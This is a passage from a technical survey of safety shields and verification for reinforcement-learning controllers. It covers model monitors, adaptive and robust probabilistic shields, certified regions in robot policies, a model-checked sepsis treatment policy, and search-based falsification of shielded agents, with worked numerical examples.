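As long as the model monitor reports no violation, the agent may choose only verified actions, and the safety proof applies. After a violation, the agent may choose any action, because the restrictions came from a model that turned out to be wrong, and obeying them might prevent the manoeuvre that would avoid a crash. Fulton and Platzer propose rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes well. No proof covers what happens until it returns, and the monitor detects a violation only after the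 unexpected movement. This is too late if, for example, a car is ten metres from an obstacle when the monitor detects that its brakes are weaker than the model assumed.

The model monitor detects an error when it observes a movement that the equations rule out. It could not detect the error on the ledge, because a slip is possible whether its probability is 0.05 or 0.15. Even three slips in a row would be consistent with the model, though at a probability of 0.05 they should happen only about once in 8,000 tries. Rejecting a probability requires collecting many observations and accepting some chance of error.

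### Several candidate models, minus the ones that fail

In their next paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer replace the single model with a set of candidates. Each candidate has its own verified controller and its own monitors. At each step the method does the following:

1. Remove every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last observed movement.
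2. Allow only the actions that are safe according to all the remaining candidates.
3. Let the agent choose among those actions, and observe the result.

Suppose a car's brakes deliver 80%, 100% or 120% of the commanded force, and nobody knows which. At first the shield has to keep enough distance for the weakest brakes. The car then brakes for one second at a commanded 2 m/s². Its speed would drop by 1.6 m/s at 80%, 2.0 m/s at 100% and 2.4 m/s at 120%. If the observed drop is 2.4 m/s, only 120% remains possible, and the shield can let the car drive closer to the one in front.

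This is falsification applied to the model instead of the policy, and it has the same limit. It cannot distinguish between two candidates that differ only in situations the agent never encounters. An active version of the algorithm therefore favours actions for which the candidates predict different outcomes. Fulton and Platzer prove that it eventually removes every wrong candidate if, in every state, some action is safe under all candidates and has an outcome that contradicts the wrong one.

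The candidates come from modifying an existing model and its safety proof together. One modification adds a noise term to the equations and widens the controller's margins to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A third fits linear equations to data from earlier runs and needs no initial model.

The first test of the method used adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. An unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than Justified Speculative Control, which uses a single model, and it earned a higher total reward. In a second test, a car passed through an intersection and then a crosswalk, where a pedestrian might stay on the pavement or step into the road.

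The safety theorem requires the starting set to include an accurate model. The experiments met this condition by design, so they don't show what happens when every candidate is wrong. In the algorithm as printed, if observations eliminate all the candidates, every action counts as "safe according to all remaining candidates" because none remain, and the shield permits everything. Justified Speculative Control also permits every action after a violation, but it does so deliberately.

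A misread sensor can cause the same damage even when the set contains an accurate model. If the true drop in speed was 1.6 m/s and the sensor reported 2.4 m/s, the method would discard the correct model and keep the one with the strongest brakes. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the agent observes the state correctly.

### Estimating an unknown quantity within an error budget

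*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to quantities that can take any value and to noisy measurements. An expert writes a model with unknown parameters and proves once, before deployment, that the shield is safe for any valid bounds on those parameters. As the system narrows the bounds at runtime, the shield becomes less cautious without a new proof.

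Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point on the track. At speed v and braking rate b, it needs

`v² / (2b)`

metres to stop. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and its true braking rate, 0.9 m/s², is unknown to the shield. Each measurement of the rate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shield wants a lower bound that is wrong with a probability of at most one in a million. This requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations. If a single measurement gives 0.9, the bound is 0.9 − 0.475 = 0.425, and the shield has to reserve 471 metres. Averaging 25 independent measurements divides the noise by 5. If their average is also 0.9, the bound rises to 0.805 and the reserved distance falls to 248 metres, close to the 222 that the train really needs.

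Each such bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. A budget of 0.001 allows 1,000 bounds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing and the shield keeps using them. Feng and colleagues prove that the system remains safe indefinitely with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must decide both without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the measurements that justify faster driving and ignore the rest, much as a researcher can test many hypotheses and publish only the significant results. The system also does not use the same measurement at two control steps, because the measurement has already influenced where the agent went.

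They compared an adaptive shield with a non-adaptive one, which keeps its initial bounds, and with no shield. These are averages over three training runs:

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, non-adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and little noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
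| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes and more noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

Both shields prevented every crash, in training and in testing. The adaptive shield reduced the return by 16% on the fixed hill and by less elsewhere, so most of the performance lost with the non-adaptive shield was due to not knowing the environment. In the river task, the robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it found the bridge, but it never learned to cross with the non-adaptive shield.

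Shielding took no more than 15% of training time. The human effort is harder to measure. The four case studies generated 32 proof obligations, of which 27 needed little or no guidance. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user of the theorem prover could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

The budget covers only errors from the declared measurement noise. The theorem also requires that the model allow every movement of the real system and that the sensor's noise have the stated distribution. In the version of the train model with unknown slopes, the designer has to state in advance how quickly the slope can change, and the proof does not apply to a track whose slope changes faster than that.

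A biased sensor is especially dangerous here because averaging removes random noise but not bias. If the true braking rate is 0.7 and the sensor reads 0.2 too high, 25 measurements will average about 0.9 and again produce a bound of 0.805. The shield will reserve 248 metres when the train needs 286. More measurements would raise the bound and shorten the reserved distance further.

### Guarding against every model in a set

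The train model constrains physical quantities such as braking force. In an MDP like the ledge example, the unknown quantities are the transition probabilities. In 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each probability and compute a shield that is safe for every combination of values within the intervals.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, runs from about 0.001 to 0.249 at 95% confidence for one slip in 20 steps. At the upper end, the three-step ledge has a risk of 0.576, so the robust shield sends the robot on the longer route. This is the right decision if the true slip probability is 0.15, but if it is 0.05, the ledge meets the limit and the robot loses time because there is too little data. The shield would allow the ledge only once the upper end of the interval fell below about 0.072, which takes roughly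 600 test steps if the robot slips on 5% of them.

The shield uses the remaining allowances described earlier, but an adversary now picks the worst probabilities in the set before the shield checks whether the allowance is large enough:

`max over P in the set of [ sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) · q(s') ] ≤ q(s)`

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie in the set, every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit in the true environment. Under mild conditions, the shield also allows a policy that earns at least nearly as much reward as any policy that is safe for the whole set.

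Each interval has a small chance of missing the true probability, and these chances add up over all the transitions. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 unknown transitions, each interval can have only a 0.00005 chance of being wrong, so the intervals have to be wider. The confidence level is separate from the risk limit. With 95% confidence and a risk limit of 0.2, there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong and the limit is not guaranteed to hold.

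The CAPS graph omits moves that never occur in the data. A confidence interval alone cannot rule out such a move, however large the sample, so the designer has to know which moves are possible, or at least the smallest probability that any possible move can have. Suppose this minimum is 0.01 and an action has led to the same next state every time. Ruling out a second outcome with an error probability of 5% then takes about 370 trials. If the 5% is divided among 1,000 transitions, it takes about 1,050 trials for this one action.

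The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and a Pac-Man game. A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Four kinds of shield were tested: one that used the exact probabilities, one that treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two robust ones, one with and one without knowledge of which moves are possible.

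The shield built directly from the observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety level with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met the required level wherever they could be built. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no policy was safe for every model in the set, so no shield existed. With slightly more data, the robust shields worked but earned less reward than the exact shield, and the gap narrowed as the samples grew. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show these differences only as curves.

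The safety measurements were fairly coarse, with 15 episodes per evaluation and three training runs. An agent that fails in 10% of episodes has a 21% chance of completing 15 without a failure, so a single evaluation could not distinguish it from one that meets Pac-Man's limit of 5%. The claim that the shields are safe therefore depends mainly on the proof, which assumes that the samples come from the true environment. If a simulator gives every step on the ledge a slip probability of 0.05, 10,000 samples will yield a high-confidence interval within half a percentage point of 0.05, and the robust shield will let the robot walk onto the wet ledge.

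### Updating the shield during training

Sampling every action in every state is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean trying dangerous actions thousands of times. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent collect the data while it learns its task. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent begins with a shield based on no data. Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm re-estimates the probabilities from all the recorded transitions and computes a new shield with PRISM.

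A shield that assumes the worst about unknowns can stop the agent from ever learning more about them. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows the action, while a robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks it. The agent then collects no new data on the blocked action, so the interval never shrinks, even if the true risk is 10%.

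Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield while exploring. At each training step, it has a 5% chance of taking a random action from all those available. In an episode of 100 steps, this happens about five times on average, and the chance that it never happens is 0.6%. When they confined exploration to the actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. The method reduces violations during training, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay below a given limit.

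The experiments covered 21 configurations, each run 100 times, which differed in the estimation method, the time between updates, the shield's horizon and other settings. The baselines were an unshielded agent and an "oracle" agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle's shield. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, even though it was penalized heavily for violations.

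Knowing the true probabilities made a large difference to performance in the gravity task, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table shows the final policies, with the adaptive shield in its default setting:

| Agent in the gravity task | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | about 4% |
| Oracle shield | 19.86 | 4.5% |

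The adaptive and oracle agents were about equally safe, but the adaptive one earned less than half as much reward. Part of the loss may come from the updates, because the agent has to adapt each time a new shield changes which actions are available. When the shield was updated every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250, the average reward in this task rose from −2.32 to 12.92, but the share of unsafe episodes also rose, to 8.2%.

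In the aircraft task, where the agent must keep its distance from another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's risk limit was 5%. The shield rarely found an action that met this limit, and when it finds none, it allows every action within one percentage point of the safest. The estimates were also more precise for the agent's first, imperfect route, which it had flown often. The narrow intervals made that route look safer than alternatives the agent had barely tried. A robust shield, which is cautious about unknown probabilities, then kept the agent on the familiar route even if a safer one existed, so this caution can make the agent less safe.

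The default estimation method carries no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals that do carry a guarantee, but these need more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Even a good estimate doesn't help if the shield's horizon is too short. In one task the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. With horizons up to 75 steps, it took the more rewarding road and became unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 or more, it took the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

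All of this assumes that the designer's list of possible transitions is complete and that the probabilities never change. A transition missing from the list keeps an estimated probability of zero however often it occurs. A change in the environment shows up in the counts, but slowly. Suppose the warehouse robot has taken 10,000 steps on a dry ledge and slipped on 500 of them, and then the floor becomes permanently wet. If the shield uses the average over all recorded steps, the estimate takes about 2,800 more steps to climb from 0.05 to the 0.072 at which the shield closes the ledge, and the robot falls more than 400 times during those steps.

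## Verifying the policy before the shield is added

Verifying a policy with its shield in place does not show how often the main policy would fail without it. A developer who later learns that the shield's model left out wet floors cannot tell how much the robot was relying on the shield. One remedy is to verify the main policy first, find the inputs on which it is unsafe, and use the shield only for those inputs. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly to save computing time.

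Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In Particle World, the simpler task, the agent moves through a small arena and has four sensors, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle to the left, right, above and below. The five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but Marabou, a tool that proves or refutes properties of neural networks, found inputs on which each agent would move into an obstacle. None of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe on every input.

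Here the formal check found violations although the trials found none, the reverse of the navigation experiment by Le and colleagues, where the formal check passed and the search found violations. The difference arises because Marabou checks the network itself on every input in a given range, rather than a graph built from recordings. Some of those inputs may never occur in practice, but the same five agents did collide in a separate test, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of episodes, an agent with a rate of 0.33% has a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

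### Certified and uncertified regions

The Particle World network has eight inputs: the four distances, the agent's position and the target's position. It has one output for each direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output, and the length of the step is 0.055 times that output. A move to the right is unsafe if

`0.055 · y_right > x_right`

where y_right is the output and x_right is the distance to the nearest obstacle on the right. If the highest output is 0.8, the agent moves 0.044 units, which is unsafe when the obstacle is only 0.03 units away.

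A certified region is a set of inputs on which verification has shown the policy's own action to be safe. The method finds these regions and uses them in five steps:

1. Take a region of the input space and run the network on randomly chosen points in it. If every point is safe, label the region safe. If every point is unsafe, label it unsafe. If the results are mixed, either split the region and repeat, or label the whole region unsafe.
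2. Run Marabou on every region labelled safe. If it finds a single counterexample, relabel the region as unsafe.
3. Merge the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones.
4. Write the merged regions as a logical formula and simplify it.
5. While the agent runs, test at each step whether the current input lies in an unsafe region. If it does, call the shield, which checks the action and replaces it if necessary. Otherwise, carry out the policy's action directly.

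The third step is necessary because Particle World agents had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, and searching all of them at every time step would use up much of the time saved. A merged region may include some safe inputs, so the agent may call the shield more often than it needs to, but never less often.

The first step uses ε-ProVe, an algorithm from Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. If less than a fraction R of a region is safe, n random points all turn out safe with probability below R^n. After n safe points, the confidence that at least a fraction R of the region is safe is therefore

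`α = 1 − R^n`

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a toy network and two points. If both points are safe, there is 75% confidence that at least half of the region is safe. With 3,500 safe points and R = 0.995, the chance of error is about one in 40 million, but up to 0.5% of the region may still be unsafe. Marabou removes this remaining doubt by checking the whole region.

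Sampling first saves a lot of computing time. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The sampling method ε-ProVe covered 90.5% of them in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

When Corsi and colleagues verified policies with Marabou, they typically counted a violation only if an unsafe action scored higher than a safe one by a given margin. A certified region may therefore contain inputs for which an unsafe action scores slightly higher.

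### Running time and safety

Preparing one Particle World agent took four to eight minutes of sampling, 1.4 to 2.3 hours of verification, and up to about four minutes of merging. The table compares a shield that runs at every step with one that runs only in the uncertified regions. A slowdown of 10× means an episode takes ten times as long as one without a shield.

| Task | Slowdown, shield at every step | Slowdown, guided shield | Steps on which the guided shield ran |
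|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40× | 13–22× | 29–45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 1–62% |

The guided shield reduced the running time by 20% to 71%. The absolute slowdowns are less meaningful because they depend on the 1,000 logical formulas that Corsi and colleagues encoded in each shield. They left the fourth step out of these tests because looking up the simplified formula was slightly slower than looking up the regions.

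The shield that ran at every step prevented all collisions in Particle World and replaced 5% to 11% of the agents' actions. The published tables give running times for the guided shield but no collision counts. Its safety is therefore supported only by the argument that the policy is safe by itself inside the certified regions and the shield checks it everywhere else.

This argument is weaker in Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way with seven lidar beams, which measure distance by laser. Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou here to save time, so the certified regions depend on sampling alone. The beams are also 30 degrees apart, and the robot cannot detect an obstacle between two of them, so they say they can guarantee only the listed rules, not the absence of collisions.

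The last column shows that one of the five Mapless Navigation agents needed the shield available for 62% of its steps and another for only 1%, although both were among the best of more than 250. A test of the shielded agents would miss this difference. If the shield became unreliable, the first agent would have far more steps without any assurance.

### A small safety module inside a large robot policy

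Marabou can verify a network with a few dozen neurons, but no current tool can verify the foundation models that robots increasingly use, which are very large networks pretrained on text and images. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the policy into two parts. A large controller reads the camera image and the instruction and summarises them in a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 neurons, receives this vector and safety sensor readings, such as lidar distances or the robot's position, and selects the action.

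Only the safety module needs verification, because the analysis covers every context vector the controller could produce. A hallucination in the controller can change the robot's destination but cannot give the safety module an input that the analysis did not cover. As in the 2024 method, the shield may change an action only outside the certified regions.

They tested the design in three simulated environments: a two-dimensional playground, an indoor space with a wheeled robot, and an outdoor space with a four-legged one. The indoor task had two versions, one with a custom controller and one with SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf model that maps images and instructions to robot actions. The results are averages over three seeds:

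| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations, no shield | Violations, with shield | Steps overridden | Success, no shield | Success, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

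The shield eliminated every observed violation while changing very few actions. If each seed had 100 episodes, zero violations in 300 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, so the improvement over 2.7% is clearer than the improvement over 1.3%.

Corsi, Kim and Fox describe the loss of performance as small, which is true of three rows. But with SmolVLA, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield changed only about one action in 90. The shield overrode the SmolVLA version nine times as often as the custom one, even though the SmolVLA version had a larger certified share. They explain that overrides also depend on how much time the robot spends in the uncertified regions and what it tries to do there.

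The paper also proves a limit on the performance lost to the shield:

`loss ≤ T · d · (uncertified share) · R_max`

T is the number of steps in an episode, R_max is the highest possible return, and d measures how concentrated the robot's visits are in one part of the input space. If the visits are spread evenly, d equals 1; otherwise it is larger. For SmolVLA, T is 500, R_max is 1 and the uncertified share is 0.088, so the bound is at least 44. Returns in this task range only from about −5 to 1, so the bound is too large to limit the actual loss.

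A physical robot then ran a variant of the indoor task 18 times with the shield and 18 times without it. It reached the goal in 61.1% of the runs either way. It collided in five of the unshielded runs (27.8%) and none of the shielded ones. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time. This is good evidence that the shield helps on real hardware, though 18 runs without a collision can't rule out a shielded collision rate as high as 15%.

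### What the certificates cover

The certificates in the 2026 robot study are probabilistic, because Corsi, Kim and Fox used an extended version of ε-ProVe and did not follow it with an exhaustive check. In simulation, they aimed for at most 0.5% of certified inputs to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. For the physical robot, they reduced the number of sampled points from 3,500 to 100 and reported the same 0.5% limit with 97.6% confidence. Under the formula above, 100 safe points in one region give only 39% confidence in that limit, and 97.6% confidence would require about 745. The reported confidence is hard to explain unless the extended version calculates it differently.

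A share of the input space is also not a share of the robot's time. Their safety theorem limits the rate of violations to

`ρ · d · (certified share)`

where ρ is the unsafe fraction of the certified inputs and d again measures concentration. With ρ = 0.005, a certified share of 0.789 and evenly spread visits, the bound is 0.4%. If the robot visits some inputs 100 times as often as an even spread would, the bound rises to 39%. The paper gives no estimate of d for its robots.

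The rules do not cover every kind of collision. In the playground, they concern only the edge of the arena, although the task also penalises hitting obstacles. The outdoor rules assume that a separate controller carries out each movement reliably. Indoors, each rule as printed applies only when several neighbouring lidar rays all measure less than 0.2 metres, so a thin pole that only one ray hits might not trigger it. On the physical robot, the software replaces a missing lidar reading with the maximum distance of 3 metres. An obstacle that reflects no usable signal would therefore look like free space, and the certificate would still apply to the incorrect reading.

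Both studies certify one decision at a time. The survey classifies Marabou and ε-ProVe as step-wise tools, and Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run. The indoor rules show how this can happen. If there are obstacles within 0.2 metres on both sides, the rules forbid all three of the robot's actions (turning left, turning right and moving forward). Ruling this out would require proving that the robot never enters such a gap.

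Other methods certify whole trajectories. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, an algorithm that repairs the controller itself so that it needs no shield. At each step, ReachECO calculates a set that contains every state the controller could reach. If this set includes an unsafe state, the algorithm looks for a different action at the last step. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that has a safe continuation one step longer.

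ReachECO then changes the controller only in the parts of the state space that need it, and repeats the analysis. It certifies the repaired controller for a fixed number of steps, or indefinitely if the set of reachable states stops growing. It succeeded on three control problems, including adaptive cruise control, but it may end without an answer on others. It also requires a model of the system's motion that includes every possible behaviour, and a controller that divides the state space into finitely many cells with one action each.

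*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) keeps the shield but has it check whether each action keeps the system inside a verified set of states. A trained network marks out this set, and formal verification confirms that, under the given dynamics, the system can always remain in it. If an action would take the system outside the set, the shield switches to a backup policy from classical control theory. The resulting safety certificate covers whole trajectories, provided that the real system follows the verified dynamics.

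*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also compares repair and shielding directly, with 200 runs for each task and arrangement of obstacles. The repaired system succeeded every time, while the shielded one succeeded in 97% and 99% of the runs in two of the settings. In the first of these, repair took 95.7 seconds in total and shielding took 573.2, because the shield had to intervene each time the system met the same obstacle again. The 1% difference in the second setting is only two runs out of 200 and could be due to chance.

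### A sepsis policy trained with a shield and checked without it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors have to adjust the treatment as the patient's condition changes. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy for this task and model-checked it with COOL-MC, a tool built on Storm. The MDP is based on about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012. It has 717 states, nearly all of them clusters of similar patient conditions. Each of its 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

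The MDP is small enough to check in full. The probability of survival is 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst. The policy first learned to imitate the best one and then trained for 25,000 episodes under a post-shield, which replaced any action that wasn't optimal for survival with a randomly selected optimal one.

The shield was not part of the system that Storm checked. The published algorithm builds the induced Markov chain by asking the trained network for an action in each state, and it contains no step in which a shield could change that action. These are some of the results:

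| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| Trained policy: the patient survives | 0.8751 |
| Trained policy: the patient survives without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors | 0.2159 |
| Trained policy: the patient at some point receives the maximum dose of both | 0.1029 |
| Any policy: highest probability of surviving without severe organ dysfunction | 0.4667 |
| Any policy: lowest probability of severe organ dysfunction | 0.4428 |
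| Any policy: lowest probability of low blood pressure | 0.5274 |

Without its shield, the trained policy thus still matches the best possible survival probability. A post-shield can correct a policy's mistakes without the policy learning to avoid them, so this result was not certain. Starting from an imitation of the best policy probably helped.

Leaving out the shield also let the check distinguish good policies from bad ones. The shield allows only optimal actions, so as long as every course of treatment eventually ends, any policy behind it, even one that chooses doses at random, has a survival probability of 0.8751.

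The same applies to a weakness that Gross found by removing inputs from the network one at a time and repeating the check. Survival dropped most when the removed input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. A second test ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of the states. The policy seems to choose the next dose mainly based on the last one and only slightly on the patient's condition, which could fail for patients unlike those in the records. With the shield on, removing any input would have left the survival probability unchanged, so the weakness would not have shown up.

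Gross cautions that the MDP is a benchmark and that the results should not guide medical practice. Clustering patients loses clinical detail, policies verified on the model may not transfer to real patients, and treatment has changed since 2012. Training, the shield and the check all use the same estimated MDP, so an error in its probabilities would affect all three, as in the wet ledge example.

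### Checking with and without the shield

COOL-MC could also check the shielded policy if the algorithm passed each action through the shield before adding it to the chain. Another study by Gross (2026), *COOL-MC*, describes no shield but makes a similar change to a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. Within 200 steps, the original policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets and a 1.1% probability of filling the store. Gross then replaced the medium-large orders with smaller ones and checked the policy again without retraining. Both probabilities barely changed, so the medium-large orders had contributed little to safety. A shield also replaces some of a policy's actions, so the same comparison would measure how much risk the shield removes.

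The unshielded result matters even when the shielded system is safe enough. Suppose that two robots each fail on 0.1% of their runs with a shield, but without one the first fails on 1% and the second on 50%. If a software fault disables the shield on 1% of the runs, the overall failure rate is

`0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00109` for the first robot, and

`0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599` for the second.

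The second robot is now more than five times as likely to fail, but checking only the shielded systems would have given the two robots the same rating.

Verifying a policy without its shield, however, does not show whether the shield would catch the failures found. It may also miss states that the agent reaches only when the fallback policy takes over. This was not a problem in the sepsis study, where the policy's own chain reached all 717 states. Elsewhere, a policy could pass without its shield and fail with it, if an override moves the agent from a route the policy handles well to a situation that neither it nor the fallback can manage. Verification-guided shielding partly avoids this problem because it checks all inputs in the chosen range, whether or not the policy would reach them.

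Le and colleagues ran Storm with and without the shield, but the fall to zero could reflect either a better policy or a less sensitive check. The counterexamples from the unshielded agent could help distinguish the two. A developer could start the simulator in the states where the counterexamples begin, switch on the shield, and see which failures it prevents.

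## Searching for failures in a shielded policy, and what the search misses

Replaying known counterexamples with the shield switched on shows whether it prevents those failures. Finding new failures requires a search. Le and colleagues used a learned critic in their search, but most other methods run the system and measure what happens.

### Measuring how close a run comes to a violation

A search makes little progress if each test returns only "pass" or "fail", because nearly all tests of a well-trained agent pass, and a pass doesn't show how close the run came to failing. Many falsifiers therefore use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about how measured quantities may change over time. STL assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it. The falsifier searches for runs with the lowest value.

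Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds:

`G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)`

G stands for "always". The margin at any moment is 120 minus the speed, and "always" takes the smallest margin in the interval:

`robustness = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)`

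In one run the driver opens the throttle fully and later releases it. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness is about 0.4. In a second run the throttle stays fully open, the speed reaches 120.2, and the robustness is about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample. A pass/fail test would give the first run the same result as a car that never moves, although the first run comes within about 0.4 of a violation.

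Traditional tools choose the next input by numerical optimisation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead gave the task to GPT-5 mini, a small language model. Its prompt contained the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of earlier runs and the time when the margin was smallest. On 21 rules from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification and falsification tools, it came first or tied for first on 14. For six of the 21, it found a violation in the first simulation, because names like "throttle" and "speed" already suggest what to try.

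For each of four other rules, the language model found no violations in ten runs of 100 simulations. FReaK, a tool that fits a simpler model to the system and computes the worst input for that model, found violations of all four in every run. It needed between 2.4 and 45.1 simulations on average, so its larger budget does not explain the difference. Two of the four rules concern the selected gear, which takes only whole-number values. Many different inputs therefore have the same robustness, and comparing them does not show which direction to search.

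### Searching for difficult situations

Search-based testing varies the agent's situation, such as its starting state or the shape of a road. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) describes a search for boundary states, from which the agent can still escape but a single wrong action can make failure certain. The search first plays the game without the agent. Whenever it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries another action. On the conveyor belt described earlier, it would ride through all five cells into the acid, back up to the cell beside the belt, which is a boundary state, and find another way round.

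Because outcomes can be random, the search has to repeat each action. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

`n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)`

repetitions. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this is 22. The tests then replay the recorded actions up to a boundary state, or to a point a few steps before or after it, and hand control to the agent. Tappler and colleagues used the method on agents that play Super Mario Bros. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the first search can be expensive and may not find any boundary states.

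Fuzzers such as DRLFuzz also vary the situation. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, walking on two legs, and driving in city traffic. They chose agents that failed in only 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests. MDPFuzz consistently found the most crashes, while SeqDivFuzz, which rewards exploration, found more varied ones. On the simple tasks, random testing did better than many of the specialised methods, and Kang and colleagues point out that studies often leave it out of their comparisons. Le and colleagues compared their search with two others but not with random testing, so it is unclear how much their guidance adds in tasks as simple as Maze.

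Running every candidate test in a simulator is slow. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, train a world model on the log of the agent's training and use it to imagine how each test would go. The model predicts when the episode ends and whether it ends in failure. If an imagined episode has a 40% chance of ending at step 50, where the model puts the chance of failure at 0.9, and otherwise ends at step 80, where it puts the chance at 0.1, the score is

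`0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42`

The method averages this score over several predicted episodes and sends only the most promising tests to the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, it found 29% more new failures than the strongest alternative in a parking task, 22% more for a humanoid robot and 79% more for a self-driving car. For a shielded policy, the log would have to come from runs with the shield on, because otherwise the world model would predict the behaviour of the unshielded agent.

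*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that searches guided by low reward miss the failures of well-trained agents, whose reward stays high nearly everywhere. Its method prioritizes situations that are likely to be difficult given the nature of the task, and takes less than half the effort of random testing. A shield probably makes searches guided by low reward even less effective, because it removes many of the near misses they would follow.

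### Training an adversary and sampling rare events

A developer can also train an opponent. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists one such approach, robustness-guided reinforcement learning, in which the opponent learns to lower the robustness. The opponent might control the wind and earn more reward the closer the drone comes to a wall. Unlike a fixed sequence of gusts, it can respond to each move the drone makes. It differs from the adversary of Le and colleagues, which controls the agent's own actions and serves only to train the fallback policy.

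The adversary must be limited to what can happen in practice. If it can push the drone in any direction with any force, it will always win, and we learn nothing about the drone. It may also settle on one successful tactic, in which case 60 violations could all be the same failure.

A probabilistic shield has to limit how often failures occur in normal use, but neither an adversary nor a directed search measures that rate. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, estimates it by making rare events common in the simulator and then correcting for the change.

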